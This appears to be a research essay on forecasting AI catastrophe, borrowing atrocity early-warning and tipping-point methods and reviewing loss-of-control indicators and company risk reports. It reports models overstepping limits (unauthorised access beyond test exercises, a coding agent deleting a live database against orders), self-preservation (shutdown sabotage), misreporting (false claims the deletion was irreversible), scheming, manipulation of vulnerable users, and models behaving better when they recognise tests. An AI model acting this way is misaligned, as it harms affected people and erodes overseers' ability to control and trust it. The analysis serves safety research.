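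Conversely, an event can cause a disaster and still be useless as a signal. In June 2010 an argument in a bar in Osh, Kyrgyzstan, grew into fighting between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks that killed hundreds. Bar fights are so common that a forecaster would get almost no information from news of one. This one was dangerous because of the tension between the two groups after the country's president fell from power in April and, on some accounts, because local leaders used the fight to drive Uzbeks out.

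In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), Clionadh Raleigh extends this point to forecasting in general. She argues that global models are built to find a consistency across countries that does not exist, and she would rather study each place separately. Valentino's results suggest that she is only partly right. Coups and new leaders seem to have some predictive value across very different countries, but the averages hide large differences between coups.

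### Opportunity and preference shocks

Valentino takes another distinction, between opportunity shocks and preference shocks, from an earlier study of civil wars by James Fearon and David Laitin. An opportunity shock makes mass killing easier to carry out. For example, a rebel army might collapse and leave its supporters undefended, or an international war might distract the outside world. A preference shock makes mass killing more attractive to those in power, such as when a new leader arrives with a more extreme ideology or an opposition movement suddenly looks able to win.

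Nearly all the main triggers Valentino found were preference shocks. Sri Lanka in 2009 is the only one of the 32 cases whose main trigger was the opposition's loss of military power. Apparently, most governments that began mass killings already had the means, and they began after a change in how threatened they felt or who was in charge.

For some AI scenarios the balance could be reversed. A scheming AI system would already have the motive and would be waiting for the means, so the events to watch would be opportunity shocks, such as an expansion of its permissions, a theft of its code or a war that occupied its supervisors. A preference shock is also possible, for instance if the system learned that its developers were about to replace it. A pure malfunction has no decision-maker, so the distinction does not apply. But if people used AI to seize power, the preceding events might look much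 like those in Valentino's table.

### AI has no past catastrophes to count

A trigger's likelihood ratio compares how often the trigger occurs before catastrophes with how often it occurs in quiet periods. The first frequency is unknown for AI, so nobody can say what share of AI catastrophes would follow an agent's escape to outside machines or a sudden jump in research speed.

Researchers can estimate the second frequency, which is how often the event occurs in quiet periods, and it limits how large the likelihood ratio can be. An event can precede at most 100% of catastrophes, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by that frequency. If supervisors caught an agent deceiving them in half of all months in which nothing worse happened, catching it again could at most double the odds of a catastrophe. An event that occurred in 2% of quiet months could multiply the odds by up to 50, or it could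 leave them unchanged. Researchers can therefore use records of harmless incidents to show that a common signal is weak, but they need other evidence to show that a rare one is strong.

Such counts would also go out of date quickly. Hazlett estimated that the yearly chance of genocide in an otherwise average crisis fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to less than 0.5% in the 2000s, a drop the other variables did not explain. AI systems change much faster than that. As companies run more agents, incidents will become more common in quiet months too, and each one will carry less information.

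Even less is known about the base rate. Four years without a catastrophe are statistically compatible with a constant risk of up to 53% a year, so forecasters have to start from judgement, and their judgements differ widely. After an event with a likelihood ratio of 5, a forecaster who began at 0.1% a year would move to 0.5%, while one who began at 10%, close to Paul Christiano's estimate for the coming year, would move to 36%. They could agree about the event and still disagree about whether it called for an emergency response.

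Atrocity forecasters faced a milder version of this problem. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that there have been too few genocides for a statistical model to find useful patterns, so the project forecasts the broader category of mass killing. AI researchers could similarly forecast serious incidents, such as agents taking control of a company's computers for several days. The substitution works for atrocities because virtually all genocides are also mass killings, and the two are similar in many ways. But a contained AI incident might differ from a worldwide loss of control in the most important condition, whether people could still intervene.

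Forecasters could also predict the outcome on a scale instead of as a yes or no. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, the conflict researcher Håvard Hegre argues for forecasting the amount of violence over several periods, which avoids arbitrary thresholds and uses more of the available information. For AI, forecasters might predict the cost of incidents or the time it takes staff to regain control of an agent. Researchers would then have data every month, but they would still have to guess how ordinary incidents relate to catastrophes.

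Experiments avoid part of the problem because researchers can create the trigger themselves. Vaid, for example, could compare agents that had seen a teammate's cheat with similar agents that had not. This comparison measures what a trigger adds far more directly than the atrocity data does, but it covers only a programming test and doesn't show how often such triggers occur in real use.

Triggers might also matter more for AI than for atrocities. Structural models help atrocity forecasters because nobody can watch 168 countries closely, and a list of 30 is more manageable. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a forecaster worried about a takeover already knows roughly where to look and mainly needs to know when. With engineered pathogens, however, far too many people might misuse a widely available tool for forecasters to watch them all. Forecasters would have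 to narrow the search mostly by using conditions such as access to the tool and to laboratory equipment.

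## Whether slow measurements can announce a sudden break

Triggers can help a forecaster judge when a catastrophe is near, but some leave only days to act. Structural conditions might give an earlier sign. Researchers who study lakes, climates and financial markets have looked for changes in ordinary measurements that show a sudden break is coming. Their theory explains when such a warning is possible and identifies breaks that would come without one.

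### Critical slowing down

Some systems change little under growing pressure until they reach a tipping point, where they shift abruptly to a very different state. A clear lake, for example, can take in fertiliser for years before it suddenly turns murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argues that very different systems behave alike as they approach a tipping point.

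The Cascade Institute compares a system to a ball in a valley. As the valley gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, and at the tipping point it does not roll back at all. This slowing is called critical slowing down, and in models it usually starts well before the tipping point. If a system recovers slowly, the next disturbance arrives before the effects of the last one have faded, so the effects pile up and the system's fluctuations grow. Each reading also resembles the previous one more closely.

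In a simple model, random disturbances of strength *s* constantly push the system away from its resting state, and it returns at a recovery rate *k*. The variance, which measures the size of the fluctuations, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart are then

variance = *s*²/(2*k*)

correlation = exp(−*k*).

| Recovery rate (*k*) | Time to recover halfway from a push | Variance | Correlation |
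|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5*s*² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1*s*² | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5*s*² | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5*s*² | 0.90 |

When *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. (In the version Scheffer and colleagues use, one disturbance arrives per time unit, so the correlations are the same but the variance rises a little less than fivefold.) Analysts look at both because stronger disturbances would also raise the variance, but in this model they would not change the correlation.

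Slow recovery also makes the variance harder to measure. Five years of monthly readings contain about as much information about the variance as 46 independent readings if the recovery rate *k* is 1 per month, but only about as much as six if *k* is 0.1.

Scheffer and colleagues expect the moment of the break to remain difficult to predict even when the warning signal is correct, because a disturbance will often tip a weakened system well before it reaches the threshold.

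### Drift, shocks and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) separates three ways for a system to tip. First, a slow change in conditions can remove the valley that holds the system, which is the case that critical slowing down describes. Second, random fluctuations can carry the system out of an unchanged valley, which the paper calls "intrinsically unpredictable". One large shock from outside would do the same. Third, conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, even though it could have adapted to the same change at a slower pace.

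The recovery rate *k* helps explain this last case. Suppose the resting state moves steadily at speed *r*. The system trails it by *r*/*k*, and tips if that distance exceeds some limit *R*. With *k* at 0.5 a year and *R* at 2, the system can follow any movement slower than 1 a year. Since *k* never changes in this model, the variance and correlation stay the same right up to the break. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues moved the planet's conditions between the same two states at slightly different speeds. The climate recovered with the speed setting at 0.18 a year, but not at 0.19. They expect similar methods could predict some breaks of this kind when the change is steady, but not the more complicated ones.

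| Kind of break | Warning from fluctuations | AI scenario that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| A condition drifts past a threshold | Possible | Staff slowly lose the skill to run essential services without AI, until a minor failure becomes unmanageable |
| A large shock hits a stable system | None | Someone releases an engineered pathogen in a healthy society |
| Change outruns the system's power to adapt | Unreliable | AI research accelerates until the people supervising it cannot keep up |

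Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis fits the first row best, although its trigger is itself a shock. In that case, critical slowing down might show that society was becoming more vulnerable, but not when the trigger would come. Gradual disempowerment might not involve a break. A takeover by a scheming system would be an outside shock to society.

The theory also assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. Courts, schools and ministries can take years to adjust to a new technology, but AI systems change within months. Fast progress in AI therefore makes a break of the third kind more likely and weakens the signals that might have warned of a break of the first kind.

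### Tests on lakes and beehives

Warning signs have appeared in measurements before some sudden shifts. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and correlation both rose as the lake approached its shift. Sediment from another lake showed "flickering", in which the water alternated between clear and murky for years before it stayed murky. Scheffer and colleagues also cite an analysis in which correlation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

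But researchers chose those eight cases because the climate was known to have shifted. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, with no threshold approaching. When they looked only at the ones that had tipped, the usual statistics gave too many false warnings. This is probably because a system that tips by chance has often just had a run of pushes in the same direction, which can look like slowing down. Straus's study of 16 atrocities has the same limitation.

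*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested these signals on long plankton records from nine lakes, comparing 44 series that led up to a critical transition with 242 that did not. The researchers prepared the data in whatever way made the signals most likely to detect the transitions. The most accurate group of methods classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly, and both figures were uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing.

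One machine-learning model flagged 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but also 80% of those that did not. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.15, so a warning would hardly change a forecast. A version trained on rescaled data flagged 12% of the series that led to a transition and 23% of the others, so its warnings were more common in lakes that did not tip.

Part of the problem was that few of the sudden changes were strictly critical transitions. O'Brien and colleagues examined plant and animal plankton separately in each lake and found a critical transition in only four of the 18 groups. Several others changed abruptly, but the theory does not predict slowing down before changes of those kinds.

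*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller test with a clearer comparison. It used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes by sensors inside ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Five hives were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

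The table shows how well each signal separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the signal did no better than guessing.

| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The fall in temperature itself did better than either sign of slowing down, but was a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm level that worked best on these same hives. With daily data, the alarm missed two of the five hives that collapsed and went off in all five that survived. With the more frequent readings, it went off in all ten, although the alarms in surviving hives tended to come later. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but a useful alarm should have done better on the data used to tune it.

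Mathematical models of a bee colony have a tipping point with slowing down before it. But in simulations, the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically detectable, and a single year of data was never enough, however often the simulated sensor took a reading. Proverbio and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the system can tip in a way that produces the signal, whether the available data can reveal the signal, and whether the signal distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that will not. For the bee colony, only the first question had a convincing yes.

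Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never have a critical transition. Calm readings are also weak evidence of safety, because in systems with many interacting parts, stable parts can hide the growing fluctuations in the one that is about to fail (*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, 2026).

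*Early warning signals* (2013) points out that many false alarms may be acceptable if missing a collapse would do much more harm. This argument is clearly strong for an AI catastrophe, but it holds only if the signal is at least somewhat more common before a collapse. If safe systems produce the signal just as often, responding to it amounts to taking precautions at random times.

### Drones and language models

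The closest application to AI so far concerns machines. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) use "loss of control" in the engineer's sense, meaning that a machine becomes unstable. They clipped the propellers of a self-flying drone and recorded its rotor speeds over 247 flights. The drone consistently shot upwards out of control with 30% of a blade missing, and occasionally did so in demanding conditions with 15% missing.

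At 10% damage the drone still flew almost normally, but the correlation in its rotor speeds had already risen. A reading from a drone with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, and at 15% damage it was higher 76% of the time. The signal worked without a model of the drone or knowledge of which blade was damaged. It had three limits that would matter for AI: it needed a healthy baseline for comparison, it depended on measuring an informative variable, and it did not show how far away the threshold was. In a follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed similar indicators for simulated robots, and these also changed well before the robots became unstable.

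Language models can also fail abruptly. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested agents in three artificial settings that required tracking a changing situation. Past a certain load, a small increase in difficulty caused a large drop in performance. The agents' picture of the situation generally went wrong before they took their first invalid action, so a monitor that checked this picture might have caught the failure early.

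However, recognising a failure is easier than predicting one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was about to get stuck in a loop. On two models, Apertus and Llama, the first alarm typically came 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words) before the loop. On a third, Mistral, the probes detected 99% of loops but gave no clear advance warning. The successful warnings came only a few sentences ahead, which could help to stop a bad answer but has little to do with forecasting a change in society.

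### Could dependence on AI show slowing down?

Two papers from 2026 suggest applying the theory to society as a whole. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) distinguish between shocks that hit a system from outside (external) and shocks that grow out of its own tensions (internal). They expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) to be an internal shock for civilisation, because it would speed up conflicts that already exist. But a ministry or company that could not adapt in time would experience it as an external shock.

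If they are right, the chance of a warning depends partly on where people measure, as it would for a takeover that began inside an AI company. Sornette and colleagues call for indicators, similar to critical slowing down, that would detect growing concentrations of power and loss of resilience, but they do not build or test any.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a more specific model, in which people lose skills that they hand over to AI. AI's capability, *K*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of a human expert. When people are fully skilled and delegate almost nothing, a temporary rise in delegation dies away at the rate

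*k* = *γ*(1 − *K*),

where *γ* is how readily people switch to AI. This is a recovery rate like the one in the simple model, and it falls to zero as AI approaches expert level. Between *K* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.85 it falls by 70%, which would more than triple the variance if disturbances stayed the same.

In simulations with random variation, average skill stayed above 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1 while *K* was below 0.80, then dropped to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90, falling most steeply near *K* = 0.85. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skill data for signs that fluctuations are slowing down, but describe the threshold as a hypothesis. They fitted the model to international school mathematics tests, which provide at most seven results per country between 2003 and 2022, enough to draw a trend but too few to show whether fluctuations are slowing.

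Their own estimates of *K*, based on benchmark scores, are 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for its successor, GPT-4. If these are right, AI crossed the critical level in a single model generation. Scheffer and colleagues warn that earlier fluctuations cannot be used to predict this kind of fast, permanent change from outside. Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work, so the critical level could still lie ahead, but the next step towards it could be just as abrupt.

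A proper test would need frequent measurements of the same thing, made in the same way, from before people depended on AI until well afterwards. It would also need data from comparable organisations that did not collapse. Employment figures have been collected regularly for a long time, but they may reflect dependence on AI as poorly as hive temperature reflected colony strength. AI companies' logs contain far more readings, but each new model changes the system that produces them. The 1,600 days from the bee simulations do not apply directly to AI, but a daily record of that length ending in December 2026 would have to start in mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

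Measuring recovery directly would require much less data. Scheffer and colleagues note that a small, deliberate push can reveal how quickly a system returns to normal. A hospital or power company could switch off an AI system for a day under safe conditions and time how long staff took to restore full service. If the same drill took longer every year, recovery would be slowing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers the relevant question about dependence to be whether people could take back delegated work in practice, and drills would help answer it. Regular drills might even preserve some of the skill they measured. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, one day in five without AI nearly doubled the skill that people retained. But staff can prepare for a drill they know is coming, so unannounced drills would give a more accurate measure.

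## Which AI warning signals track drift and which track triggers

A drift signal tracks slow change in a structural condition, and a trigger signal is evidence that a dangerous event has begun. Regular drills could provide a drift signal by showing how dependent a hospital had become on AI, but they would not show that the AI was about to fail. An alarm about an agent copying itself to an outside computer would be a trigger signal, and it would not measure slow change. Proposals for monitoring AI often list both kinds together, although they call for different responses.

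### Four sorting tests

Speed is the simplest way to tell drift from triggers. Structural conditions usually change over months or years, while triggers unfold within hours, days or weeks. Speed also determines how often someone needs to measure a signal. A quantity that doubles every four months grows almost threefold between half-yearly reports, so an accurate report can be badly out of date before the next one appears.

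Drift and trigger signals also differ in whether they are evidence of exposure or of an event happening now. If the yearly hazard is *r* × *q*, where *r* is the number of triggers per year and *q* is the chance that each becomes a catastrophe, a drift signal helps estimate *r* or *q*. A trigger signal is evidence that a trigger has occurred. The distinction matters because high exposure calls for repairs and an event in progress calls for containment.

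Another useful test is whether removing the cause behind a signal would prevent the harm or only delay it. Cutting off agents' access to a power grid prevents every catastrophe that needs that access, while stopping one agent's escape may only delay the harm if thousands of copies have the same motive. The test requires guessing what would have happened next, and it has exceptions. For example, stopping the only person who intends to release a pathogen could prevent the harm altogether.

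The last test is who can see the signal, because a government can make little use of a signal that only an AI company can see. This test does not separate drift from triggers.

The table applies these tests to 15 proposed signals. The entries are judgements, and those about removing the cause are the least certain.

| Signal | Speed | Evidence of | Removing the cause would | Who sees it first | Type |
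|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trend | Months | Exposure | Prevent many kinds of harm | Developer, then outside testers | Drift |
| AI's share of AI research | Months | Exposure | Mostly delay harm | Developer | Drift |
| Permissions given to agents | Days to months | Exposure | Prevent harm that needs the access | Companies using the agents | Drift |
| Use in critical infrastructure | Years | Exposure | Prevent or limit harm | Operators | Drift |
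| Concentration of power | Years | Exposure | Prevent some kinds of harm | The public, in part | Drift |
| Human dependence on AI | Years | Exposure | Prevent or limit harm | Employers, if they test for it | Drift |
| Safety culture in laboratories | Months to years | Exposure | Prevent some kinds of harm | Staff | Drift |
| Incident rate | Months | Exposure | Depend on the fault behind it | Developer | Drift |
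| Evaluation awareness | Each new model | Exposure, and weaker tests | Make other signals more reliable | Developer and testers, in part | Drift |
| Crossing a capability threshold | Months, with a date attached | Exposure | Mostly delay harm | Developer | Mixed |
| Single incident | Hours to days | Either | Delay harm if the fault remains | Company or victim | Mixed |
| Breach of containment | Minutes to days | Event | Delay harm if the motive remains | Company's security staff | Trigger |
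| Theft of model weights | Hours to days | Event | Prevent misuse by that thief | The thief | Trigger |
| International crisis | Days to weeks | Event | Delay harm if systems stay fragile | The public | Trigger |
| Sudden capability jump | Days to weeks | Event | Delay harm if rivals are close | Developer | Trigger |

The speed of a change alone doesn't show whether a signal tracks drift or a trigger. For example, one software update can give thousands of agents new access overnight. That access is still a structural condition, because the agents keep it and it need not cause harm that day. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access its task needs, and taking the most care in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Companies that reviewed their agents' access this way could also count how many agents had more than they needed.

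The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is an event that creates a lasting condition. Nobody can recall the copies, so the risk stays higher even if the thief does nothing for months.

An international crisis is the easiest trigger to see, but news of one contains no information about AI. A war could start a collapse that automation had already made possible, or give a scheming system a good moment to act, so a crisis is more worrying when the drift signals are high.

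Outsiders mostly learn about safety culture from mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own document, reports that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous content. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosed lapses, including unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company that publishes its lapses can look more careless than one that hides them, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of safety culture. The time staff took to notice each lapse would be more informative.

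### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions. Ability usually rises gradually, but the developer's obligations change as soon as a model crosses the threshold, even though that model is hardly more dangerous than one just below it.

Such a line is useful because gradual change rarely gives anyone a reason to act this month rather than next. But it is hard to agree on when a model has crossed it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, which had seen private data, was less sure that the July models were still below the line.

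A small calculation shows how far apart such judgements could be. If two methods of measurement always differ by the same ratio, they will date the crossing differently by

gap in dates = doubling time × log₂(higher estimate / lower estimate).

The date of crossing an exactly defined threshold can still be uncertain. If Anthropic's true speed-up doubled every year, METR's lowest and highest estimates of it, 1.1 and 2.9, would imply crossing dates about 17 months apart.

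Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may be an improvement, but it makes it harder to compare findings about whether a threshold was crossed from one report to the next.

A line drawn at full automation may also come too late, because research could already have sped up greatly by then. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February judgement that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

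Some thresholds do mark a sudden change in the world. Suppose every round of AI improvement leads to another round *k* times as large. The total improvement is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5, the first improvement ends up doubled, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. In this simple model, a slow rise in *k* would end in a genuine trigger. METR's figures describe how fast models are improving but do not directly reveal *k*, and in practice shortages of computing power could stop the process well before infinity.

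A sudden capability jump differs from crossing a threshold because it departs from the previous trend. Testers can recognise one only if they know the trend and their tests are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and judged the model roughly in line with the trend. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its ability. If a much stronger model had taken the same tests, METR might have had trouble telling how much stronger it was.

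### Incidents and incident rates

A single incident may be a trigger while its damage is still spreading. Once people contain it, it mainly adds to the incident rate, which is a drift signal.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had switched on real internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. One such run was enough to show that this could happen, but estimating how often it happens takes all 43, which give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

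Testers could compare that rate with a later model's, but only if both models were tested under the same conditions. The UK institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This change is sensible, but because of it, a lower rate in future tests would not prove that models behaved better.

The choice of denominator matters even more when incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, from cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth case and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. It found no others as severe, so the rate fell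 to one in 120 million. Most of this 2,500-fold drop comes from adding transcripts of other activities rather than from the models becoming safer.

The fourth case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Even a trigger can be identified months after it happens.

Small counts make trends hard to see. Suppose a company has four serious incidents in one half-year and eight in the next. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 19% chance of at least eight of the 12 falling in the second period. So the doubling could easily be due to chance, but waiting for a clearer trend would mean waiting for more incidents.

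Companies also need to count incidents both per agent and in total. If the number of agents triples while each agent's incident rate halves, total incidents rise by 50%. The falling rate suggests that the agents are better behaved, but emergency staff still have more incidents to handle. The total is closer than the rate to *r*, the number of triggers that society faces.

### Evaluation awareness

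Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that people are testing it. Like most drift signals, it can grow from one model to the next, and as it grows, behavioural tests become less reliable.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of situations when it does not recognise a test, and always behaves well when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

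observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time, which is its true rate. If it recognises 20% of tests, it would misbehave in 8% of all tests. If its successor has a true rate of 20% but recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 4%, so the measured rate halves even though the true rate has doubled.

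Good results also become weaker evidence as *a* rises. To rule out a true misbehaviour rate of 1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 3/(0.01 × (1 − *a*)) tests without misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 |

More testing would not help if the model recognised every test, and testers do not know *a*. They can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of test awareness in some simulated deployments. They chose their main case studies from runs without such remarks, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

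*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites 2025 tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Part of the apparent improvement after safety training may therefore have come from awareness of being tested.

Training can weaken signals in other ways. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. Mowshowitz's list of lapses includes a case where training exposed a model's reasoning to grading. Such grading may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to people monitoring the model.

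Testers could compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its real use. If it behaved much better in tests than in similar real tasks, they would have reason to distrust the test results. The comparison fails if the model behaves well everywhere while waiting for a rare opportunity.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has produced the most detailed list of warning signs for loss of control. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted "indications and warning", a method US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Their indicators are behaviours of AI systems, and an indication is documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred, in a laboratory or in real use.

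The framework draws on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers between April and October 2025, as well as expert interviews and two crisis simulations. The last column of the table below sorts its seven indicators by the tests used here.

| Indicator | Behaviour | Signs to look for | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning; invented explanations | Drift, until the system acts |
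| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour adapted to how susceptible each person is | Mixed |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Different answers in tests and real use, or to different users | Drift, as a rate |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update | Mixed |
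| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or data beyond its limits | Unusual network connections, permission requests or data transfers | Mostly trigger |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations | Poor results in new settings; success by harmful methods | Drift |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment | Unlogged changes or retraining; unexpected changes in its parameters | Drift |

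Self-preservation can be a sign of drift when it is a tendency, or a trigger when it is a specific act. In one set of experiments that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That figure measures a tendency under laboratory conditions. A single act of sabotage by an agent running real infrastructure could be a trigger.

Manipulation can be hard to detect even when a model often manipulates the users it targets. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research in which models learned to exploit vulnerable users while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a random sample of 50 users has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

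Model and behaviour drift also includes the possibility that a system starts improving itself. Self-improvement over a few weeks or months would be an accelerator, and it would become a trigger if it escaped human control.

The framework then combines indications into levels:

| Level | Main criteria | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use | Drift |
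| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Drift |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator | Mostly drift |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or behaviour growing in frequency or sophistication | Drift |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm | Drift and possible triggers |
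| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale | A catastrophe in progress |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the framework, Ritika Verma says the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause, reassess and intervene before risk escalates. The criteria are not yet precise enough for this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite orders to change nothing. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The researchers match the case to the indicators for deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore meets several level 4 criteria, but it also fits level 2 because it was isolated and quickly contained.

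The criteria set no time period for counting incidents and no denominator, such as the number of agents in use. If old incidents count forever, the level can hardly fall. If companies run ten times as many agents, incidents may become "widespread" even if each agent is safer.

A more basic gap is that all seven indicators describe AI systems, and none measures how much society depends on those systems. Only one of the six level descriptions, for level 5, mentions critical infrastructure. The framework would work better alongside Apollo Research's measures of deployment and access, which can show how much damage a given behaviour could do.

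The military comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an absence of indicators is much less reassuring with AI. A large invasion requires troops and fuel to move first, so Cold War analysts could take some comfort when nothing moved. A scheming AI system does not have to reveal itself before it acts, though any indicator that does appear is still a reason for concern.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their framework: AI could escape control by a route nobody has foreseen, systems could already be in wide use by level 4, and these systems act faster than people can respond. In February they took no formal position on the current level, though their examples from real use mean that level 1 no longer fits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* has since applied the framework to the summer's incidents and found a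 worrying convergence of indicators.

### Safety that depends on limited capability

Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk had been low in July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

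METR's reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although METR changed none of its own conclusions.

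An AI system that is not capable of carrying out a takeover is safe in that respect, even if it has a motive that no test has found. This protection disappears as the system becomes more capable, and companies are trying to make it more capable.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a system that is capable of causing one, inclined to do so and able to get past the safeguards. If *c*, *m* and *s* are the chances of these three conditions, each given the ones before it, then

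risk = *c* × *m* × *s*.

In an invented example, *c* is 1%, *m* is 10% and *s* is 50%, so the risk is 0.05%. If *c* rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%. To keep it at 0.05%, alignment and safeguards together would have to become 50 times as effective, reducing *m* × *s* from 5% to 0.1%. A more capable system would probably also be better at evading safeguards, so *s* might rise too.

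A low-risk judgement that depends on *c* therefore holds only for a limited time, even if it was correct at first. METR published its October review more than three months after 15 July, the date Anthropic's report covered. Extending such a judgement to a newer model requires either testing that model or showing that something other than limited capability now keeps it safe.

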